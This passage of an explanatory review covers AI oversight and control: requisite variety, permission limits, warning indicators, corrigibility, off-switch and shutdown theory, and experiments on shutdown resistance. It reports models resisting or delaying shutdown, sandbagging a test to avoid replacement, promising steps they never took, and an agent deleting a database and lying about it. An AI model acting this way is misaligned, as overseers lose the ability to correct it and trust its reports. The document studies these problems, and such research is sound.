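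The law "owes nothing to experiment", as Ashby puts it, because it describes how one can arrange entries in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways of designing a controller. The proof is sound, but it applies only if the table fits the case. Nobody can list every kind of trouble that a general-purpose agent might cause, and two people could reasonably count the same faults differently. The company can therefore use the law to see which changes would help, but not to work out how many responses it needs.

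Chin and colleagues add that responses count only if people will use them. They distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). In 2014, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians. A company has the same problem if it can withdraw its model within minutes but needs the signature of an executive who is asleep. The number of failures also matters, because staff who can easily handle one faulty agent may be helpless if a thousand copies go wrong at once.

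### How well overseers must understand the system

Overseers also need to know which response to choose. Chin and colleagues take a theorem by Conant and Ashby to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model (a representation, not an AI model) of whatever it is trying to influence. The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). If the title is right, a company that doesn't understand its AI cannot control it well, but the proof establishes much less than the title suggests.

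Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Here *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator assigns one fixed response to each state of the system.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in a way that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome 2. This regulator is not optimal, because shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without raising the entropy.

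In this sense, a "model" is just a rule for responding. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure, as it usually does. A commenter adds that low entropy need not be good. If a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator that does nothing may produce the most predictable outcome and so count as optimal. Another commenter replies that by "good" Conant and Ashby meant only that a regulator keeps things regular. The first commenter also quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper and worked out his own version of what it might have been meant to prove.

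The post offers a repaired theorem with stronger conditions. A regulator first receives information about a system and must store what it will need later, when a second piece of information in effect decides which of many tasks it faces. Suppose that any difference in what the regulator could have learned about the system would change the best action in at least one task. Then a regulator that stores nothing unnecessary must still store everything the first information revealed about the system. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model, but prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having one.

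The repaired version fits the company's position quite well. Its safety team studies a new AI model before release without knowing which incident it will face in June, so the team needs to understand anything about the model that might affect its decision then. That is a lot, but much less than a full explanation of every output. If the team will only ever have to decide whether to switch the model off, it needs to understand even less.

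Conant and Ashby also point out that when a system changes, its regulator's model must change with it, which matters for a capability jump. Their theorem holds only over periods in which the system's statistics stay roughly constant. They also distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. Its skin can also sense cold air, which lets the body respond before the blood cools. Regulation by error always lets some error through, so a company that learns about its model's faults mainly from incidents will keep having incidents. To prevent them, it needs to know their causes, and a new kind of model may fail for new reasons.

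### Stronger overseers or a more restricted system

The company can meet Ashby's law in two ways. It can strengthen its overseers by hiring more experts and giving them better tools, or it can restrict what its agents can do. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* compares similar options in defence. Stronger overseers are like a fencer without armour, who has to watch his opponent closely and meet each attack with the right parry. Restrictions are like a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows to almost nothing without the tortoise needing to know what hit it. *The Law of Requisite Variety* treats the shell's effect as "buffering", which reduces the variety of responses the regulator needs.

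Stix and colleagues propose restricting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's job and the setting in which it does that job. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as a web browser or a link to a bank. Permissions are what it is allowed to do with those means.

Suppose a bakery rents the company's agent to handle its invoices. Stix and colleagues would first assess whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The bakery is clearly low-risk on both counts. For each affordance, they would then ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. The agent needs access to the bank account to pay suppliers, but could also use that access to empty the account. The baker lets it pay known suppliers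 up to £500 and requires it to ask about everything else. This follows the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues also warn that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

These restrictions make the agent less useful. An unusual invoice has to wait until the baker looks at it, and an agent without email access can't chase a missing delivery. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep one part of an organisation in line with the rest usually limit what it can do. Restrictions can even defeat their purpose, since managers who dictate every step to people they hired to solve a hard problem may not get the solution.

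The cost also gives people a reason to loosen the restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems broader access in more critical settings. They think society will then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Society would have to prevent any such trigger from causing a loss of control for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

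Some restrictions would survive a capability jump better than others. If the bakery's agent has no link to the bank, replacing it with a far more capable agent doesn't create one, though the new agent may be better at persuading the baker to add one. The £500 limit depends on a judgement about how much harm an agent could do £500 at a time, and someone would have to make that judgement again for the new agent. It is also much easier to list what an agent could do with a bank link than with a web browser.

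### Compatible goals within the organisation

Chin and colleagues' fourth condition is that the goals of the organisation's parts, including any AI systems that help with oversight, must not conflict in the work they share. Their goals can otherwise differ. A delivery company has no reason to care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, provided he practises after work, but it has a problem if he wants to steal the parcels it is trying to deliver.

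The conflict is often unintended. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened, and staff responded by opening fake ones. If the AI company paid its safety team for each review completed, the team might rush through many reviews. Conflicts also arise between equals. Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing software that reacted to each other's prices. The programs raised the price of one book above $23 million, even though Amazon wanted the book to sell and both sellers presumably did too.

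Inspecting either program alone might not have found a fault, because the trouble came from how they interacted. Two of the AI company's safeguards could interact just as badly. One might stop agents that behave strangely, while the other automatically restores any agent that stops unexpectedly.

### Mapping who controls what

Safety engineers have a method for finding such problems, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a matter of control. An accident is a failure to keep the system within its safe limits, whether or not a part broke. Older methods trace accidents to broken components, which works well for machines whose behaviour is fixed. They are less suited to a system that learns, or to one whose components all work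 as intended but together cause harm.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding hazards in advance. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next, they look for control actions that would be unsafe and work out what could cause each one. The cause might be the controller's rules, its picture of the situation, the sensors that inform it, the means by which it acts, or a delay between them.

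For the company and its customers, part of the map might look like this:

| Controller | What they control | Feedback they get | Feedback they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | Release of new models | Test results before release | Incidents after release |
| Company's safety team | Limits on the model's behaviour | Complaints from users of its own app | Complaints from people using customers' software |
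| Customer's manager | The agent's daily tasks | The agent's summary of its work | An independent record of what it did |

Everyone in the table has the authority to act and could follow the rules perfectly. The board might still approve a model without knowing that its predecessor was causing trouble, because nobody was responsible for telling the board. The manager is in a worse position, since her only information about the agent comes from the agent itself. An inspector who checked each person and machine separately could easily miss both gaps.

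Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their approach on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They limit the analysis to a simple control structure and say the approach doesn't yet fully cover systems that have many AI agents, lack a single controller, or recursively improve themselves. They leave open whether it could apply to superintelligence. During recursive self-improvement, AI systems would take over jobs that people had done, so somebody would have to keep redrawing the map of the control structure.

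### Whether warning signs would come in time

Even good channels for feedback are of little use unless overseers know what to look for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An indicator is something that would signal danger if it happened, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

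- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing aligned
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, meaning the systematic creation of false beliefs in people
- self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as extra permissions or outside help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that happened to work in training
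- drift, a gradual weakening of alignment as people use and update a system

Goal misgeneralisation is perhaps the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report evidence of all seven signs, so their warning scale measures how widespread and serious the signs have become. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, consistent patterns appear across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed.

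The levels can be hard to apply. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated, which suggests level 2. But they also see three indicators in it, along with concealment and obvious harm, which belong to level 4. Two officials reading the same report could therefore disagree about whether there was an emergency.

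Timing is a bigger problem. An army usually takes days or weeks to mass at a border, and it is visible by satellite. Some of the seven indicators might be similarly visible, since a system that acquires resources without permission may leave traces in network records. Drift appears only over repeated rounds of use, and during a capability jump each model might be in use too briefly for anyone to notice it. Scheming and deception are even harder to detect, because overseers see them only when the concealment fails. A system that became much better at concealment would produce fewer warnings, which its overseers might take as a good sign.

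The scale also depends on counting incidents, so it confirms a trend only after it has begun. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that the time between detection and intervention may then be too short to contain them. They add that future systems may cause a loss of control in ways nobody has foreseen, which no list of indicators would cover.

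Overseers could save some time by deciding in advance how to respond to each warning, as intelligence agencies do. For example, an AI company might commit to postponing its next release if one of its agents conceals a serious error from a customer. Nobody would then need to meet to decide what to do, although the company would still have to delay the release when the warning came.

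## What control requires of the system: accepting correction and shutdown

Even if overseers do everything right, they keep control only if the system accepts correction and shutdown. A company may notice a fault at once and send the correct order within a minute, but the order achieves nothing if the system ignores it. Some researchers expect capable systems to resist both correction and shutdown, even if nobody builds them to value their own survival.

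### Why a system might avoid being stopped

Suppose somebody sends a robot to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper. Staying on would help with almost any other task too, so systems with very different goals could all have a reason to avoid shutdown.

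A similar argument applies to changing a system's goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to minimise delivery times and later want it to consider the drivers' safety too. The change is a loss when measured by delivery times alone, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it, even if it understood that the programmers had meant to include safety all along.

The argument has four premises:

- The system chooses its actions for the sake of their results.
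- Those results lie far enough in the future for a shutdown to interfere with them.
- The system knows that people might stop it and can do something about it.
- Nothing else it values, such as doing as people ask, outweighs the benefit of staying on.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, and that staying on could advance one of them while setting back the rest. If its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would probably set back many of its own goals too.

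Some researchers have tried to replace the premise with a mathematical proof. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Because shutdown closes off every other state, most possible reward functions (rules that score outcomes) favour staying on. However, training does not pick a reward function at random, an objection Thorstad makes to a related theorem that assumes a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For example, a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either, even though there are many more ways to misbehave around an unattended snake than to walk past it. The theorems make it plausible that developers have to train against shutdown resistance, but they don't show that the training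 will fail.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown reward

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a system that has no reason to resist in the first place. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, which includes at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
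- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Obedience alone doesn't meet this definition. An agent that always stops on command but has persuaded its operators never to give the command is not corrigible.

Programmers could try to penalise deception and tampering. Soares and colleagues reply that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalties didn't cover. They compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to build a toaster that doesn't get so hot.

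Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when its programmers press a button. In one model of this, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent earns the value of its normal work if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward *c* if they do and it shuts down.

Say that normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can leave them to decide. It can also interfere, which reduces the value of its normal work to 9. By reassuring them it lowers the probability to 0.1, and by provoking them it raises the probability to 0.9. Its expected reward is then:

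| Reward for shutdown | Leave them to decide: 5 + 0.5*c* | Reassure them: 8.1 + 0.1*c* | Provoke them: 0.9 + 0.9*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 3 | 6.5 | **8.4** | 3.6 |
| *c* = 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| *c* = 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If the reward for shutdown, *c*, is 3, the agent does best by preventing shutdown, and if *c* is 15, by causing it. The agent leaves the programmers alone only if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowered its payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, this range would shrink to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by influencing people, so a reward that worked before a capability jump might not work after it.

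Soares and colleagues prove that both failures can occur whenever the agent can interfere in these ways. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't press the button itself might do damage to make somebody else press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that this problem is less serious than it seems, because an agent with access to its own off button would use it, so one that escaped human control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone.

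The programmers could also set *c* to exactly the value of the work the agent would lose, which makes the agent indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. Carey and Everitt note that it might not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure that it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating helpers that disobey. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

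### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give a system a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is, so it can learn something from the human's decision to switch it off.

The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

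- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either beneficial or harmful. This is because such a human blocks the action only when it would do harm.

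Real people make mistakes. If the human wrongly blocks a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the robot does better to bypass the off switch, even though its only objective is to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

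The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.5, deferring beats acting only when the human's error rate *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure should defer to someone who errs 5% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should not.

This is a serious problem when a system knows much more than its overseers. A capability jump would make the questions harder for people, which raises *e*, and make the system surer of its answers, which lowers 1 − *p*. The system could therefore stop deferring to its overseers even if their skill had not declined.

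If the system's confidence is justified, bypassing the overseers benefits them on average. The danger is a system that is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine one that must maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about which drugs to use and doesn't question the mistaken goal.

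Critics also object that the system's uncertainty will shrink as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that shows the effect. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here 𝔼[*π̇*] measures how closely the human's permission follows the action's true value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, *σ*² falls towards zero, and so does the first term. If the human might still overrule the robot by mistake, the second term remains and the robot does worse by deferring.

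Developers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The robot may also have sources of information other than the human, so it might disable the switch, find out elsewhere whether the action is good, and then decide. Giving the overseers better information may not help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a case where each side can know things the other doesn't, and shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less.

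### Shutdown instructability

The main example that Carey and Everitt use for their behavioural definition of control is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window after the user closes the old one. A system has shutdown instructability if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human asks. Formally, *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is a request to shut down and *S* = 0 means that the system and any helpers it created have shut down.
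- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that continuing would be worse than stopping. The system has to behave in a way that keeps this true, for instance by not hiding its plans.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average. Formally, 𝔼[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0, where *U* is the value to the human and 0 is a neutral result.

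The caution requirement rules out an agent that is obedient only because nobody would ever order it to shut down. For example, an agent could make itself so indispensable to a hospital that patients would die if it were switched off. The staff would then have good reason to leave it on however badly it behaved.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning its expected value to the human is at least zero. Whenever stopping would be better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and an obedient system complies. The result is therefore at least as good, on average, as stopping every time, and caution guarantees that stopping every time is worth at least zero.

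The proof allows some harmful behaviour. A system might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, provided the good outweighed the harm. The conditions also apply to a system and a person together, so a system that is safe with one user may not be safe with another. Staff at the invented bank could stop its AI instantly but couldn't recognise the weaknesses in its code, so the bank had obedience but not vigilance.

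Vigilance is probably the hardest condition to maintain during a capability jump. A person who understands very little about a system can remain vigilant by asking it to shut down every time, but that makes the system useless.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

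One of these theorems applies to an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't care about tampering as such. It will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

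Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm and because the agent may care about people's wishes. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. On this view, Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. That seems right, but it offers less reassurance about an agent that acts early to prevent anyone from asking.

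Thornley's own solution is to give the agent gaps in its preferences. He calls the rule Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown. Under POST, an agent may prefer one ten-hour trajectory to another but has no preference between a ten-hour trajectory and a one-hour one.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a pound more. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be unable to choose if the doctor's salary rises by a pound. Thornley wants the agent to lack a preference in this second way about how long it runs, so that a better offer for running longer doesn't make it prefer to do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through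 POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply "Neutrality+", under which the agent does the best it can for each possible length while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent in a factory would work well whether its shift lasted one hour or ten, and would use no resources to change the odds of either.

The main objection is that such agents give up too much. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to use the extra time to collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long game offers. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, it would collect 50.5 on average instead of 100.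 Cullen and colleagues report near-perfect "usefulness", but they compare the agent only with the best possible result for the game length it chose.

How much this matters depends on who decides when the agent stops. If its overseers decide how long it runs, an agent that makes no effort to run longer is what they need. But many jobs require the agent to keep itself running, and a neutral warehouse robot might not recharge its battery. Companies in a close race might be unwilling to accept this handicap.

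Researchers also disagree about whether the gaps would last. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves until they close the gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies a central claim in that case, that such agents end up choosing strategies that are worse whatever happens. The answer matters most for systems that can rewrite themselves. A different proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. It greatly reduced bad behaviour in early tests on grids and language models, but those tests were small.

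### Whether existing models stop when told to

Present models do not reliably accept shutdown in experiments. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under the most forcefully worded instruction.

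Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a less alarming explanation, which is that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear to them which took priority. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The rate rose to 84% when the instructions mentioned that it should allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. It stayed at 100% even when the researchers told the model that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with the clear instructions.

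One critic replied that the models had followed the reasoning that worries people, because an unfinished task gave them a reason to avoid shutdown and a clear order only outweighed it. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is not evidence of such a tendency. Clearer orders solve the problem on either account, at least for now, but they would become less effective if training on longer tasks strengthened the models' reasons for finishing.

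In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed uncertainty about who had sent a shutdown request. They inserted requests to stop into records of agents doing software work, and let the agent check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers.

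They also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake stop request in the data that the agent was reading. In that last test, stopping was the mistake. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the highest failure rate:

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
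|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance is therefore caution about who is giving the order, and an agent that stops for anyone is also dangerous. But doubt about authority can't explain all the failures, because about 61% of those in the recorded conversations came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some agents explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. Others agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than defiance.

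Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score on the test if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a harder test. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, giving up access or reporting its own error. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the person needed never happened.

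Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in *SurvAIval*, yet it ignored at most 1.1% of signed requests in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model may obey a direct order to stop and still be unreliable when people trust it to act against its own continuation. The definition in *SurvAIval* is also broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay, though a cautious employee might do the same.

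Zhang and colleagues changed one detail at a time to find out what the agents were protecting. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Confused instructions can't easily explain that difference. However, a coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted at least as often when a budget cut threatened an ordinary tool as when it threatened them. Both explanations seem partly right, which fits the weak but consistent evidence of self-preservation that Uuk and colleagues found in earlier studies.

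Based on these findings, it is safer to schedule a shutdown than to ask the agent to carry it out. When the agent had to take the final step itself, 82% of the cases of self-preservation blocked the outcome, compared with fewer than half when the change would go ahead unless the agent interfered. Overseers also need to check what the agent did, because its words matched its actions in only 43% of the cases of self-preservation. In another 35%, it promised to take the step and never did.

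Even a low failure rate can be too high for reliable control. If a company sends 10,000 stop requests a day to agents that ignore 0.3% of them, 30 agents would still be running. The experiments also show no steady trend as models improve, so one model's record is a poor guide to how the next will behave. The most capable models resisted most in the maths study, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant when they could check a signature. In *SurvAIval*, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest.

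## Arguments that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

Better training might stop present models from ignoring orders, but some writers argue that no training could do the same for a superintelligence, because controlling one is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people call something impossible either when somebody has proved it so from stated assumptions or when they just can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy sets out to show that control is impossible in the first sense.

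### Yampolskiy's case against complete control

His main argument goes through the four types of control that he illustrates with a self-driving car:

1. Explicit control fails because no system can follow the order "Disobey!"
2. Delegated control puts the system in charge, so people aren't.
3. The two types in between, implicit and intention-based control, give up some control or some safety.
4. No type therefore offers both complete control and complete safety.

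The second step is stronger than the first, which concerns only orders that overseers don't need to give. Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy is right that this isn't control, because the system would serve a wiser version of humanity and overrule living people whenever the two disagreed.

He illustrates the third step with a graph in which control falls as autonomy rises, but he doesn't really prove it. He accepts that a compromise between control and autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He claims only to rule out having both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He thinks anything less is inadequate when failure could mean extinction, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk. Someone could accept the whole argument and still not know whether the risk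 is one in ten or one in a billion.

Yampolskiy also reproduces a proof that nobody can control every advanced AI system. Even if developers have proved that a program is safe, anyone who gets a copy could remove the safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. This is a good reason to guard the copies, but it doesn't show that the original was uncontrollable.

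### Unpredictability and unverifiability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system smarter than people will do, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives a short proof. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it. By definition nobody is that smart, so nobody can make those predictions.

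Control seldom requires predicting a system's exact actions, and overseers mostly need to predict that it will stay within its limits. Someone playing against a far stronger chess program can't predict its next move, but can predict that it will move its bishops diagonally and stop when the computer loses power. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but he expects prediction to be hardest with superintelligence in unfamiliar areas. A capability jump would repeatedly put overseers in unfamiliar situations.

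*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that people can never be certain an AI system is safe, because every verifier must itself be verified. If a program checks the system, people need a second verifier to check that program, a third to check the second, and so on. The chain typically ends with a human whose own reasoning nobody can verify. More checking makes an error less likely but cannot rule it out.

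The same applies to the calculations behind a bridge. A verifier can also be much simpler than the thing it verifies, so people can examine it closely. The regress undermines claims of certainty, but it gives no reason to think that a verified system is as risky as an unverified one.

### The halting problem

The best-known impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version 2021) builds on Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would finish, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

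Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program with any input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
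4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise doesn't.
5. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since no program can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an odd perfect number and stop if it finds one, and HaltHarm would then open the floodgates of a dam. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to settle whether an odd perfect number exists, and every other question of this kind.

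Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system can run any program, takes input as complex as the state of the world, and can take at least one harmful action. They define containment as stopping the system when it would do harm and otherwise letting it act. Containment therefore requires computing Harm, which no program can do.

The proof that Harm can't exist is sound, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the result applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are still confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, which may well be right but doesn't follow from the theorem.

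Their definition of containment also requires a judge that misses no danger and raises no false alarms. A cautious judge could block every action it could not confirm was safe, which would stop all harmful actions but also some harmless ones. In the example, an engineer could refuse to connect the program to the dam.

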